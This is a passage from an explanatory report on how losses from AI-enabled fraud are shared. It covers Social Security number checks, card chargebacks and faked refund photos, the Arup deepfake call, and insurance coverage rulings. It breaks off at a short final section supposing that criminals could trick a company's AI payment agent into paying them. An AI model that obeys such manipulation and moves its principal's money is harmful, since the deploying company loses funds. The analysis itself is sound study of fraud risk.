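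Recent growth is just as uncertain. *What Is Real?* repeats another report's claim that synthetic identity fraud rose eightfold worldwide in 2025, but gives no sum of money. Better detection could account for some of the rise. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Fraud Losses Stabilize, But AI-Driven Threats Are Eroding Trust* (2026), partly funded by TransUnion and Mastercard, found that fraud on newly opened accounts surged in 2025, while combined American losses from identity fraud and scams fell by $9 billion, to $38 billion. The study also counts victims, which can't include invented people.

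### Checking the number with the government

A lender cannot tell from Daniel's application that his Social Security number belongs to a child, but the Social Security Administration can. In June 2020, on orders from Congress, it launched an electronic service that lets lenders check, with the applicant's consent, whether a name, number and date of birth match its records. Daniel's details would not match, however convincing his forged driving licence looked.

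The check would not catch the criminal posing as Rachel Ortiz, because all her details match. If every lender used the check, criminals would have more reason to steal whole identities. To stop them, lenders need proof that the applicant is the person described. The policy paper that accompanies the bankers' report therefore recommends digital driving licences, according to Help Net Security's *Financial groups lay out a plan to fight AI identity attacks* (2026). Such a licence depends on a secret cryptographic key, which a criminal cannot fake with an AI-generated face.

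The number check costs little compared with the losses it can prevent. Under the fees in the Social Security Administration's *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025), a lender that makes 10,000 checks a year pays $5,100, or 51 cents each. Preventing one loss of $14,400 would cover the fee for almost three years.

Yet far fewer lenders signed up than the agency expected. It had projected 123 direct users and 1.1 billion checks a year. By late 2023 it had 25 direct users and about 77 million checks, although GAO found that most of those checks were on behalf of some 946 institutions that used intermediaries. The agency raised its fees to make up the shortfall, and the price of seven million checks a year rose from $276,500 in 2019 to $4.5 million in 2023. Biometric Update's *The Trump administration says it has a plan to expand eCBSV access* reports that industry representatives warned of a "death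 spiral" in which higher fees would drive away users and force fees up again. The agency cut its fees in 2025.

Lenders also found the answers hard to use. A "no" could mean an invented person, a typing error or a surname changed after marriage, and a lender that refuses an honest applicant loses a customer. The Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* page now says the service will identify which detail failed to match.

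### Whether the public pays for prevention

By law, users must cover the full cost of the service, but according to Biometric Update, the Social Security trust funds, which pay for pensions, advanced the money to develop and operate it. The agency had spent $62 million by September 2023 and collected about $25 million in fees. A year later, $25.5 million was still outstanding, and the agency expected to recover it by the end of the 2027 fiscal year. If lenders keep using the service, their fees will repay the public money. Even if they never repaid the rest, the loss would be less than 1% of TransUnion's $3.3 billion.

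The bankers' other proposals would cost taxpayers more. They want federal grants to help states modernise their identity systems, and a bill in Congress, HR 7270, would have the Treasury run a grant programme. They also want permission to use the number check when someone opens a bank account, which could make it harder for scammers to set up accounts in invented names to receive stolen money.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partnership to Help Financial Services Firms Address Gen AI-Related Cyber Risks* argues that government has to be involved because it is the only authoritative issuer of identity credentials in the United States. That explains why the government must run the identity check, but it doesn't justify making taxpayers fund it, since lenders chose to offer credit online to people they never meet, and they keep the profits.

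A better argument for public money is that one lender's check protects others. The lender that gave Daniel his first card could lose only $500. At 51 cents a check, it would have to stop about eleven such losses for every 10,000 applicants to cover the fee. The check would also have spared the next lender a $15,000 write-off and kept Maya's number out of a stranger's credit file, but the first lender cannot charge either of them for that. A subsidy for checks on first-time borrowers would address this, as would a rule requiring every lender to make the check, though the rule would leave the cost with the industry.

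## Card payments, chargebacks and faked refund claims

When a criminal uses someone else's card, the cardholder can normally get her money back, and the bank that refunds her can often make the merchant pay. A shop that ships a $400 coat to a thief may then lose both the coat and the payment.

### How a disputed charge moves

Suppose Helen finds a $400 charge from an online clothes shop she has never used. She tells the bank that gave her the card (the issuer), and it refunds her. The issuer then checks whether the rules of the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, let it reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. If they do, the issuer takes the $400 from the bank or processor that accepts cards on the shop's behalf (the acquirer), and the acquirer takes it from the shop. If they don't, the issuer bears the loss.

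Helen's right to a refund comes from federal law. Regulation E applies if she used a debit card, and a separate law, which caps her liability at $50, applies if she used a credit card. The chargeback is a matter of contract. Visa says its rules govern its client financial institutions, and each acquirer binds its merchants through its own agreements with them. The networks can therefore move a loss between issuers and merchants without changing what the cardholder gets.

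If the shop has gone out of business, the acquirer can be left with the loss, so it has a reason to vet the merchants it signs up. Nobody disputes purchases on a card issued to an invented person, so the issuer bears those losses.

### In-person, online and authenticated purchases

In a shop, the chip on a card produces a new code for each purchase, which a counterfeit card cannot do. Under Visa's rules, the merchant bears the loss from fraud if the card has a chip and the merchant does not use it. If the merchant does use it, the issuer generally bears the loss.

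An online shop cannot read a card's chip, so it normally bears the loss when someone pays with stolen card details. Liability usually shifts to the card issuer if the shop uses 3-D Secure, a system that lets the issuer check the buyer, for example by texting her a passcode or asking her to approve the purchase in her banking app. According to ChargebackStop, a company that sells chargeback services, Visa assigns liability for fraud disputes automatically on this basis, without anyone reviewing the evidence.

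The merchant and the issuer both gain from better security under this rule. The merchant avoids the loss by requesting the check, and the issuer, which runs the check, pays if a criminal gets past it. The rule assumes that a person is there to approve the purchase, which may not be true when software does the shopping.

European law requires strong authentication for many electronic payments. ECB and EBA (2025) found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require such authentication. Sellers abroad may be riskier for other reasons, so authentication probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Criminals have adapted by targeting exempt payments and tricking cardholders into approving fraudulent ones.

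### One $400 order, three frauds

Suppose the coat cost the shop $240, delivery costs $10, and the shop pays a $12 card fee that it does not get back after a refund. Its processor charges $20 for each chargeback. An honest sale earns the shop $138.

In the first fraud, a criminal buys Helen's card details and uses them to order the coat, and the shop does not ask for authentication. The issuer refunds Helen and recovers the $400 from the shop through the acquirer. After returning the payment, the shop has lost $282 on the coat, the delivery and both fees.

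In the second case, the shop asks for authentication. This would stop many thieves, but Helen's thief phones her with a clone of her son's voice and persuades her to read out the passcode. The issuer still has to refund her, minus at most $50, and it cannot charge the $400 back to the shop.

In the third case, a genuine customer, Leo, pays with his own card and receives the coat in perfect condition. He then uses an AI image tool to add a rip to a photo of the coat and asks for a refund. If the shop refunds him and lets him keep the coat, it loses $262. Authentication would not have helped, because it only confirms who is buying.

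| | Stolen details, no authentication | Stolen details, authenticated | Faked photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardholder | Loses nothing | Loses nothing, or up to $50 | Keeps the coat and the $400 |
| Issuer | Loses nothing | Loses $400, or $350 | Loses nothing |
| Acquirer | Loses nothing | Loses nothing | Loses nothing |
| Shop | Loses $282 | Earns its usual $138 | Loses $262 |

If the shop refuses Leo's request, he can ask his card issuer to dispute the purchase, claiming that the coat arrived damaged. According to the payments company Seamless Chex, Visa does not automatically assign liability in such disputes, so the two sides exchange evidence. If Leo wins, the shop loses $282.

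The shop could take the case to arbitration. Visa charges $600 for a ruling, according to *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship*, a guide from Chargeflow, which handles disputes for merchants. The loser normally pays the fee. The shop would be risking $600 to recover $400, so it would need a better than 60% chance of winning to expect a gain, before counting its staff's time.

Authentication also loses sales, because some honest customers give up when a shop asks for another step. Preventing one $282 loss offsets about two lost sales at $138 each. If one order in 1,000 is fraudulent, the check pays for itself only when it drives away at most two of the other 999 customers. This may be why some shops accept the risk of fraud.

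### How debit card losses divide

The latest American figures are for 2023 and come from the Federal Reserve's December 2025 report, *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. They cover debit and prepaid cards from large issuers, generally those with assets above $10 billion, and exclude credit cards.

| Fraud losses | Merchants | Issuers | Cardholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2011 | 38% | 60% | 2% |
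| **All, 2023** | **50%** | **28%** | **22%** |
| Online, phone and mail purchases, 2023 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Counterfeit cards, 2023 | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Lost or stolen cards, 2023 | 23% | 49% | 27% |
| Prepaid cards, all types of fraud, 2023 | 1% | 42% | 56% |

Merchants' share of fraud losses has grown largely because more shopping has moved online. Purchases made without presenting a card rose from under 10% of debit transactions in 2009 to 34% in 2023, and they accounted for more than half of fraud losses. Merchants' share of the losses on these purchases fell slightly between 2011 and 2023.

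The cardholders' 22% share is surprising because federal law limits what most of them should lose. Prepaid cards explain part of it, because some, such as gift cards, fall outside the usual caps. But cardholders also bore about 14% of the losses on ordinary debit cards used over networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Some may have missed a charge or reported it too late, and issuers may have wrongly rejected other claims. The report does not separate these causes. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found in February 2026 that cardholders' loss rates on ordinary debit cards were trending upwards both in person and online.

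The merchants' half is an estimate, because issuers report how much they charge back and the Federal Reserve assumes that acquirers pass all of it on to merchants. The data also omit fraudulent refunds that merchants pay directly, so they would not include Leo's $400.

### Refund claims made with AI

Many merchants refund customers based on a photograph because shipping back and inspecting a cheap item would cost more than the item is worth. The trade publication Practical Ecommerce points out that this works only if the photograph shows the actual product. People could already fake damage with editing software, but image generators have made it much easier.

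*Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of faked refund claims. It draws on interviews with 29 people who worked for merchants or shopping platforms in China. Interviewees described fake mould on durians, fake cracks in shoes, and one doctored photograph used to claim compensation from four shops. Some merchants asked for video, but customers mostly declined. One merchant spotted a fake because the break in a plastic phone case looked too neat.

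Chinese shoppers mostly pay by bank debit or mobile wallet, so a dispute goes to the platform instead of a card issuer. Platforms often refund buyers without requiring a return and leave the merchant with the loss. The researchers recruited interviewees who had dealt with refund fraud, so the interviews are good evidence of how it works but not of how common it is.

American cases look similar. According to Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026), the bedding company Boll & Branch received photographs of torn sheets, one with an AI watermark. Staff asked the customer to show the damage on a video call and never heard back. The company then found a handful of other suspicious images. Bogg, a bag maker, saw such claims only a couple of times a month.

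More recent reports involve food. In October 2026 a Dubai café accused a customer of using an AI-generated photograph to claim a delivery refund (Husain, 2026, *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster*). In November a Los Angeles pizzeria caught a customer with a fake picture of a burnt pizza (Song, 2026, *AI Refund Scam*). Reported cases like these probably involve the cruder fakes, since merchants can't report the ones they believed.

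Companies that sell fraud prevention describe a much bigger problem. Forter, one such company, reported a 15% rise in AI-doctored refund claims (Gülen, 2025, *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests*). It calls AI-generated damage claims the fastest-growing form of return abuse (Retail Gazette, *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams*). Nobody can convert the 15% rise into a sum of money without knowing how many claims there were before.

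Modern Retail also cites an estimate from the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns, a returns company, that 14% of American retail returns are fraudulent and cost more than $100 billion a year. The estimate covers every kind of return fraud, and experts told Modern Retail that AI-made images were not yet the most popular method. Fraud using such images was probably still a small part of the total in early 2026.

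The simplest defence is to ask for the product back. Leo would then have to drop his claim or rip a coat he wanted to keep. Boll & Branch is considering requiring returns from some customers, and Bogg already requires them for suspicious claims. This makes honest customers wait longer for their money. It also doesn't help restaurants, because a pizza can't be usefully inspected by the time it comes back.

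### Fees for merchants with many disputes

Card networks also charge for high rates of fraud and disputes. Visa merged its earlier schemes into a single monitoring programme in 2025 (Visa, 2025). Each month it adds up a merchant's fraud reports and disputes and divides the total by the merchant's number of settled transactions. A merchant is "excessive" if this ratio reaches 1.5% and it has more than 1,500 cases, according to the processor Checkout.com (*What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud*). The ratio limit was 2.2% until April 2026, and still is in a few regions. Acquirers face lower limits of 0.5% and 0.7% across all their merchants.

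Visa charges the acquirer $8 per case when it classifies a merchant as excessive, and the acquirer may pass the fee on to the merchant, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*. A shop with 100,000 transactions and 1,500 cases in a month would pay nothing, but with one more case it could owe $8 on all 1,501 cases, or $12,008. Merchants with too many disputes can also lose the ability to accept cards.

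The programme gives acquirers a reason to take action against careless merchants, but it also makes fake claims harder for merchants to refuse. Visa counts the number of cases rather than their dollar value, and a dispute still counts if the merchant wins it, according to Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026). A refund paid before the customer goes to his bank does not count as a dispute. A shop close to the limit may therefore pay Leo even if it is fairly sure he is lying.

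### Whether shoppers pay through prices

No study appears to have measured what share of fraud losses merchants pass on to customers. In the Federal Reserve's data, merchants lost $8.75 to fraud for every $10,000 of debit purchases, so passing on the full amount would add about nine cents, on average, to a $100 purchase. Refund fraud would add to that cost.

Like lenders, merchants will find it easier to pass on losses that their competitors also face than losses caused by their own weak checks. The losses can also affect shoppers in other ways, such as slower refunds.

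Merchants also help pay for the issuers' share through the fee they pay the issuer on each purchase. *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, by the Merchants Payments Coalition, which lobbies for lower card fees, argues that merchants prepay for fraud this way. Debit card rules and loss data give this argument some support. For most debit purchases on large banks' cards, federal rules cap the fee at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price, with an extra cent for banks that meet fraud-prevention standards. Regulators included the 0.05% to reflect fraud losses, and large issuers' fraud losses in 2023 were 0.0496% of purchases.

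### Why cards protect victims better than transfers

European customers bore about 85% of transfer fraud losses in 2024 but only 38% of card fraud losses, according to PwC Legal's summary of the European authorities' data. Their share of card fraud losses varied by country, from 12% to more than 87%.

Part of the gap comes from the type of fraud. A thief with stolen card details makes the payment himself, while many transfer scams persuade the victim to send the money. The difference between 85% and 38% therefore doesn't measure how much better off the same victim would have been with a card.

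Suppose Helen orders a $400 coat from a fake shop that a criminal built with AI, and nothing arrives. If she paid by card, she can dispute the charge for non-delivery even though she authorised it, but if she paid by bank transfer, an American bank would normally owe her nothing. The acquirer has to return a card payment even if the shop's owner has vanished, whereas a bank that received a transfer usually has no such duty.

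Card protection is weaker when the merchant is honest and the fraud happens afterwards. If a fake investment adviser persuades Helen to buy $400 of cryptocurrency with her card and send it to him, the exchange has delivered what she paid for, so she will probably have no grounds for a chargeback.

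## A company deceived by a fake executive, and its insurance

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. He had been suspicious at first, but he sent the criminals HK$200 million ($25.6 million), according to Fortune (2024). He made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts (National Law Review's *Corporate Fraud and Institutional Liability in the Age of Deepfakes* (2026)). He discovered the fraud only when he checked with a senior colleague. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reported that all the money had gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January.

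A company deceived by a fake executive cannot get a chargeback, because it paid by bank transfer, and it can rarely use the refund rules that protect consumers. It can try to get the money frozen before the criminals move it, and it can claim on its insurance.

### What Arup lost

Neither Arup nor the police appear to have said publicly whether the company got any money back or had insurance for such a loss. Arup (2024) put the cost of the fraud, including associated costs, at £25.4 million. That is about £5 million more than the stolen money was worth at the time. The figure would probably have been much smaller if Arup had already deducted a large recovery.

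The next year's accounts, Arup's *Financial Statements and Reports For the year ended 31 March 2025*, list no further cost or income from the fraud among the exceptional items. A large insurance payment would probably have appeared there, although Arup could have recorded a small one elsewhere or received a payment later. Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting* reported that the incident "had now been resolved". In its note on the fraud, Arup wrote only that it had completed its review and considered the incident isolated, and did not mention recovering any money.

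The charge cut Arup's pre-tax profit that year by more than a third. Trusts own the firm for the benefit of its current and former staff, so those people bore much of the final loss unless somebody reimbursed Arup.

A company that reports the fraud sooner can recover its money. In March 2025 criminals used a deepfake of a chief executive on a Zoom call to get an employee to send about $499,000 from his company's account. When they asked for another $1.4 million the next day, he became suspicious and alerted the bank. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered roughly all of the $499,000, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 in a Scam* (2025), whose title gives the amount in Singapore dollars.

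### Why refund rules leave companies out

The American Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the planned EU refund for bank impersonation protect only consumers. Britain's compulsory refunds also cover businesses, but only those with fewer than ten staff. If an American company pays by wire, Article 4A treats an order from an authorised employee as the company's own.

The usual argument for this difference is that a company can protect itself in ways a pensioner cannot. It can require two people to approve a large payment, negotiate security terms with its bank, and buy insurance. The bank also knows little about what happens inside the company. A $2 million payment may be normal for a builder that buys steel, and the bank cannot tell whether the finance clerk has spoken to the real director.

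These arguments are strong for a firm with 18,000 employees but weaker for an eleven-person firm whose bookkeeper handles every payment. In Britain the eleven-person firm is just above the size limit and has no right to a refund, so it depends on having bought the right insurance. A nine-person firm deceived by the same call could recover up to £85,000.

### Which policy might pay

Two kinds of policy might cover a loss like Arup's. Crime insurance covers theft, including theft by employees. Cyber insurance mainly covers losses from a breach of the company's computer systems or data, such as investigation costs and lost business. Either may include separate clauses for computer fraud, funds transfer fraud and social engineering, the industry's term for tricking people into acting against their own interests.

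| Type of cover | Typical trigger | A deepfake call that persuades an employee to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of computer security | Someone gets into the company's systems or data without permission | Probably no cover if the criminals never entered the systems |
| Computer fraud | Fraudulent use of a computer directly causes a transfer | Courts disagree about similar email scams |
| Funds transfer fraud | A criminal gives the company's bank a fraudulent payment order | Often no cover, because the employee gave the order |
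| Social engineering fraud | An employee relies on an impostor's instruction | The best fit, if the policy accepts a spoken instruction |

Arup believes the criminals did not compromise its systems. *Deepfake deception*, by the insurance law firm Kennedys, warns that insurers may argue in such cases that no covered "security failure" occurred.

Many standard cyber policies exclude payments that employees were tricked into making, because cyber insurers expect crime insurance to cover them, according to *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (DeField, Weeks and Moore, 2026). Standard crime policies may exclude them too, unless the company buys an endorsement (an amendment to the policy) that covers them.

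Even a policy that covers the fraud usually has a sublimit, a cap on one kind of loss that is lower than the policy's overall limit. DeField and colleagues say the sublimit is often $250,000 or less. The company may also have to bear a fixed amount of the loss, called a retention, before the insurer pays. In their example, a company with a $100,000 sublimit and a $1 million retention would receive nothing for a $900,000 loss. A company can buy extra crime insurance that raises its total coverage to several million dollars.

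Low sublimits explain many of the court cases. Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* describes a policy that Travelers sold to SJ Computers, which paid up to $100,000 for social engineering and up to $1 million for computer fraud. The maximum payment would have been ten times higher if the court had classified the loss as computer fraud, but the court refused to do so.

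The rulings below concern email scams and human impostors. None involved a cloned voice or face, so their effect on deepfake claims depends on the policy wording.

### Whether the employee's payment breaks the link

Computer fraud clauses usually require the loss to result "directly" from the fraud. When an employee receives a false instruction and then orders the payment, insurers argue that the employee's decision caused the loss.

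The federal appeals court for the western states rejected that argument in 2022. After receiving an email that seemed to come from a superior, an employee of a company called Ernst told the bank to wire $200,000 to the account on a fraudulent invoice. The policy covered loss "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit’s Fraudulent Payments Coverage Ruling Has Implications for Cyber Insurance Purchasers* (2022). The court held that the email directly caused the loss. It also applied the funds transfer fraud cover, even though an authorised employee had instructed the bank, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commercial Crime Policy Covers Loss Involving Fraudulent Email*.

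A Mississippi court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2020, after a manufacturer wired more than $1 million to criminals posing as a supplier. The insurer accepted the claim under the social engineering clause, and the court ruled that neither the computer fraud nor the funds transfer fraud cover applied (Hinshaw's *Computer Fraud and Funds Transfer Fraud Coverages Not Triggered by Social Engineering*).

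The same issue arose for the Office of the Special Deputy Receiver, an Illinois non-profit that manages the affairs of failed insurers, after a hacker entered its finance chief's email account in June 2021. Posing as the finance chief, the hacker told staff to wire money for new investments, and they sent about $6.85 million in eight wires. The office recovered nearly $3 million through the banks and sought the remaining $3.98 million from two insurers, HSB Specialty and Hartford.

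HSB paid under its social engineering cover, which had a $250,000 sublimit, but refused to pay under its computer fraud cover. It argued that employees had caused the loss by sending the wires. In March 2025 the trial judge refused to dismiss the claim against HSB. Simpson Thacher's *Illinois Court Addresses Scope Of Coverage For Losses Arising Out Of Cyber-Crime* (2025) reports that she relied on the policy's definition of computer crime, which included the fraudulent "input" of electronic data into computer systems. She reasoned that sending an email requires such an input and that each wire was a direct response to the emails. The ruling did not decide whether HSB had to pay.

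A deepfake video call might satisfy this wording, because the false voice and picture reach the employee's computer as data and lead the employee to pay. HSB could reply that this reading would turn every dishonest video meeting into a computer crime. The company would have a harder case if the cloned voice came over an ordinary telephone, since the call may put no data into its computers.

Many scams combine a call with an email. In a New York case, a supposed lawyer phoned an employee of the medical software company Medidata to request a wire. The employee asked executives for confirmation, and an email then arrived that seemed to come from the company's president. The court ruled that Medidata's computer fraud cover applied, and an appeals court agreed (Mealey's *Email Phishing Scams and Computer Fraud Coverage*). A company could rely on the email in the same way if a criminal phoned with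 a cloned voice and then sent a forged email, but this precedent would be less useful if the criminal only phoned.

### Hartford's exclusion for emailed instructions

The same office lost its case against Hartford for a different reason. Hartford's policy had one amendment that covered computer fraud and another that covered email fraud up to $250,000. The email cover applied only if the instruction seemed to come from a customer or someone acting for one, and the company had to make certain checks on transfers above $50,000 (Brown and Mirilovic (2026), in *Brief and Supplemental Appendix of Defendant-Appellee Hartford Fire Insurance Company*). An instruction from a fake finance chief asking for money to invest did not qualify.

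The email amendment also excluded any other loss that resulted "directly or indirectly" from a payment made "in reliance upon a fraudulent instruction sent to the Insured through electronic mail". The office argued that this exclusion limited only the email cover, not the computer fraud cover. It also argued that the messages had not been sent "to the Insured", because the hacker had sent them within the office from its own account.

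The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected both arguments on 18 June 2026 (Illinois State Bar Association's *Office of the Special Deputy Receiver v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2026)). It held that the exclusion applied to the whole policy, and that an email to an employee is an email to the company, whoever sends it. According to Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Finds That Fraudulent, Hacker-Directed Employee Transfers Not Covered*, the court also said the computer fraud cover still had value because it applied to frauds that did not rely on emailed instructions.

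A lawyer who represents policyholders criticised the result on the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog, calling the policy "Swiss cheese" and pointing out that the office might have been covered if the hacker had used an internal chat instead of email. The court's reading of the policy is hard to fault, so the criticism is better aimed at how insurers sell such policies. Few buyers would expect computer fraud cover to exclude one of the most common kinds of computer-assisted theft.

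A spoken order on a deepfake call would fall outside this exclusion. But if the criminal then emailed the account numbers, Hartford could argue that the loss resulted at least "indirectly" from an emailed instruction. Even without that email, the deceived company would have to show that the call was a fraudulent entry of data into a computer system it operated.

### The impostor who did not fit the definition

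The law firm Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino had bought social engineering cover, but its policy did not describe the fraud the firm suffered. In May 2024 a man calling himself David Casteel hired the firm to collect a debt. A cheque for $158,850 arrived from the supposed debtor. The firm deposited it, kept its $425 fee and wired the remaining $158,425 as the client instructed, but the cheque then bounced.

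Spinnaker's policy covered instructions supposedly from one of the law firm's employees or from someone who "exchanges, or is under contract to exchange, goods or services" with it. The real David Casteel had never been a client, but the firm argued that the impostor had become one by signing the fee agreement. The Mississippi court reasoned that if the man giving the instruction was the client, he was not impersonating one. Simpson Thacher's *No Coverage Under Cyber Policy For Law Firm Defrauded By Imposter* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit on 31 March 2026.

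Imitating the company's own finance chief would usually meet this part of the definition, because the finance chief is an employee. A subsidiary could have trouble meeting it if the criminal imitated an executive of its parent company, unless the policy also counted the parent's staff as employees.

The larger problem is that the policy required "an instruction transmitted via email", according to the fuller wording in PropertyCasualty360. An order given only by telephone or video would not qualify, however convincing the imitation. If the criminal also emailed the account details, the company could argue that it had relied on that email. That email might bring the loss within Spinnaker's cover, but it could also remove the loss from Hartford's.

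### Several payments under one limit

A company can meet every definition in its insurance policy and still bear most of the loss. On 19 December 2023, Perry & Perry Builders received an email, apparently from its steel supplier, asking it to pay two invoices. It sent $601,866.25 and $272,997.45 to the criminals' account less than a minute apart. Its insurers accepted the claim and paid the $250,000 limit, which left $624,863.70 of the $874,863.70 loss uninsured.

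Perry sued for another $250,000, arguing that each payment was a separate claim. In March 2026 a Texas federal court ruled for the insurers. It doubted that the number of losses could depend on Perry's "own bookkeeping choices". An endorsement in the policy also capped all cyber-crime losses at $250,000 "regardless of the number of Claims [or] Cyber Crime Incidents". According to National Law Review's *Texas Federal Court Reinforces Single Limit for Social Engineering Loss* (2026), this endorsement alone would have decided the case.

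Suppose a company with this policy lost $25.6 million in 15 transfers after a deepfake call, as Arup did. If the limit applied to each transfer separately, the insurer would pay $3.75 million. If one limit applied to all 15, it would pay $250,000, or about 1% of the loss. In either case, the company would bear most of the loss, even if the policy clearly covered deepfakes.

### Whether insurers dropped deepfake cover in 2026

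There is little evidence for some commentators' claim that cyber insurers generally stopped covering deepfake fraud in January 2026. Smart Insurance AI (2026), an anonymous blog, refers to a "January cutoff" after which companies that renewed their policies might have lost cover without noticing.

That month, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts wording that many American insurers use, introduced a standard exclusion for generative AI in another type of policy, commercial general liability insurance. *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, by the technology law firm Fenwick, explains that the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. Such policies mainly pay when other people bring claims against the company. They would not normally replace money that an employee sent to a criminal, so the exclusion did not take away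 any cover for deepfake theft.

Fenwick describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of AI-related cover for now, and notes that some insurers have confirmed that they cover deepfake fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that liability insurers were adding exclusions while cyber insurers did the opposite.

Individual policies may still exclude deepfake fraud. The cyber insurer Coalition said in *AI Advancements Are Reshaping Cyber Insurance Coverage* that some competitors were moving to add explicit exclusions for deepfake incidents. It named none of them and was promoting its own policy, so this is weak evidence of how common such exclusions are. *2026 Cyber Insurance Trends* (2026), from the training site OLTraining, also says in general terms that wording on deepfake fraud is tightening.

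Coalition has two deepfake endorsements that are easy to confuse. The first, announced in March 2024, extended coverage for funds transfer fraud to include a "fraudulent instruction transmitted through the use of deepfakes". It can help replace stolen money, subject to the policy's limits. The newer Deepfake Response Endorsement pays for a forensic report on a suspected deepfake, legal work to remove it from websites, and public relations advice. According to IA Magazine's *Coalition Adds Deepfake Response Endorsement* (2026), it is aimed at companies whose reputation a deepfake has damaged. None of these services replaces a lost payment, although Smart Insurance AI presents the endorsement as cover for fraud.

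The broadest AI exclusions are in policies that protect directors and employers from lawsuits. Fenwick reports that several insurers now exclude claims arising from any use, development or deployment of AI. If shareholders sued a company's directors for failing to prevent a deepfake theft, such an exclusion might leave the directors without cover, even if the company's cyber policy paid part of the loss from the theft.

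Whether a policy adds or excludes deepfake cover also affects who has to prove that AI was involved. American courts generally expect the policyholder to show that a loss falls within the cover and the insurer to show that an exclusion applies. If the call was not recorded, a company relying on a deepfake clause may be unable to prove that the voice was synthetic, as may an insurer relying on a deepfake exclusion. A clause covering fraudulent instructions by any means would avoid the problem, because the company would have to prove only that the caller was an impostor.

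### Whether call-back checks prevent fraud

Insurers often cover a loss only if the company made certain checks before paying. The most common check is a call-back, in which an employee confirms a new account number or an unusual order with the person who supposedly sent it. According to DeField and colleagues, some policies require a separate call, while others also accept an email.

Calling a number the company already has on file is a good defence against a cloned voice, because imitating the finance chief does not by itself let a criminal answer the finance chief's phone. Even a convincing video meeting offers no such protection if the criminal arranged it.

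Email confirmation is much weaker. In the Illinois case, staff asked questions about the wires, and the hacker answered them from the finance chief's own account. Medidata's employee also sought confirmation and received a forged email. A policy that accepts email checks may therefore pay for frauds that the checks did not stop.

No published study appears to have measured how much fraud these conditions prevent, but a calculation shows when they could change a company's behaviour. Suppose a company makes 500 payments a year to new or changed accounts and each call-back takes $10 of staff time, so call-backs cost $5,000 a year. The company has a 1% chance each year of losing $900,000 to an impostor, and the calls would prevent 80% of such losses. The calls are worth making because they save an average of $7,200 a year, which is more than they cost.

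If insurance covered the whole loss without conditions, the calls would save the company nothing, and it might stop making them. With a $250,000 limit, the company would still bear $650,000 of each theft, so the calls would save it $5,200 a year, slightly more than they cost. Because the company already has this reason to check, the condition adds less incentive than it would under full insurance. For thefts of $250,000 or less, which the policy covers in full, nearly all of the financial incentive comes from the condition.

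This assumes that staff do what the company wants. Hartford told the Illinois office that following the office's own policies "would likely have prevented the loss", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Agency that oversees troubled insurance firms for state sues to recover millions*. Hartford had an interest in blaming the office, but if it was right, the office already had suitable rules and its employees didn't follow them. It probably would not have helped to add another rule in an insurance policy that the person making the payment may never have read.

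In the SJ Computers case, the chief executive called the supplier to confirm a change of bank details and left a voicemail. The supplier had not called back when the deadline on the forged invoices arrived, so he paid. If a policy made coverage conditional on actual confirmation, he would be in much the same position as someone who had never called.

Call-back conditions probably prevent fraud at companies whose payment software will not release the money until a second person records the call. Where employees have to remember to make the call, the conditions are more likely to lead to refused claims than to prevent fraud. Insurers could do more to prevent losses by testing a company's payment controls before selling the policy, and by reducing the payout after an honest mistake instead of refusing it. They already ask detailed questions about controls in their application forms, and a wrong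 answer can give them another reason to refuse a claim.

### Who pays through premiums

Insurance spreads part of these losses across the companies that buy it. Suppose 1,000 companies each buy $250,000 of social engineering cover, and five of them claim the full amount in a year. The insurer pays $1.25 million, so each company has to pay $1,250 in premiums to cover the claims, plus a share of the insurer's costs and profit. Like banks and merchants, the companies may pass some of the premium on to their customers.

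No clear evidence shows that deepfake fraud has made cyber insurance more expensive. OLTraining reports that many buyers saw flat or slightly lower premiums in early 2026 because insurers were competing hard. That evidence is thin, and cyber premiums also reflect ransomware and data breaches. Coalition added its deepfake response services at no extra charge, but the services probably cost it far less than reimbursing stolen payments would.

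Low sublimits also keep premiums down by leaving large losses with the victim. Other policyholders' premiums helped pay $250,000 of Perry's loss, and Perry bore the remaining $624,863.70. A company that size may have to cut spending or raise prices, but it cannot spread the loss over thousands of other businesses as an insurer can.

Insurers can reduce the total loss as well as spread it, because they have money at stake and have experience tracing payments. Coalition says it recovered $31 million for policyholders in 2024, sometimes with help from government agencies. It also says many businesses hesitate to report incidents because they want to investigate first and avoid a claim. If premiums rise sharply after any report, companies have a reason to wait, and the delay may give criminals time to move the money.

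## AI agents tricked into paying a fraudster

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as buying or paying, with little human involvement. If a company lets one pay its bills, a criminal can take the company's money without fooling any of its employees.

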